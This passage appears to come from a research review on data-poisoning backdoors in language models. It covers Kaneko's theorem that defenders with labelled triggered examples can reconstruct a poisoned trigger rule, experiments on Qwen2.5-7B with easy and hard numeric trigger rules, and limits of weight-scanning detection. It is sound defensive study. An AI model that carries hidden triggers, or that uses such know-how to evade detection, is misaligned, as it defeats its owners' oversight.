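Kaneko (2026) proves part of this difference in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Suppose an attacker can plant a rule for recognising triggers by training a model on a certain number of examples, with the rule entering only through their labels. A defender who has the same number of examples, correctly marked as triggered or not, can run the same training and get a working copy of the rule, in the form of a model that responds only to triggered inputs. It follows that poisoning can't plant a rule that no efficient method can learn from examples.

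Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret multiplier, added the products and divided by 1,024, and the list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. The table shows how accurately Qwen2.5-7B separated new triggers from other lists when the attacker backdoored it and when a defender trained it on the same number of examples; guessing gives 50%.

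| Triggered training examples | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 48% | 50% | 49% |
| 100 | 58% | 57% | 51% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 76% | 49% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |

The attacker and defender improve together when the rule is easy, but neither does better than guessing on new lists when the rule is hard. The attacker's model still reaches 85% accuracy on its training lists under the hard rule, because it memorises the labels without learning a shortcut.

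The theorem's main limitation is that the defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, which an owner who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't have. Kaneko treats getting these examples as a separate problem from reconstructing the rule, and the theorem covers only the reconstruction. In one experiment, an existing search method found the examples by running the backdoored model. The search worked well when the trigger required up to eight phrases to be present, but mostly failed when it required ten.

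Khilar presents the successful scans as a practical instance of Kaneko's claim, but the claim applies only loosely. Kaneko's defender starts with triggered examples and trains a model, while Khilar's method has no such examples and examines a weight difference. Kaneko's theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that scanning the weights will find a poisoned backdoor, and the undetectability proofs don't show that scanning must fail.

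How strongly a negative scan suggests that a model is clean therefore depends on where the model came from. If the owner trained it on web text, the most likely attacker could change only the data. But a stranger who supplied the finished weights may have chosen them directly, and for some kinds of network, no examination of the weights could then rule out a backdoor.
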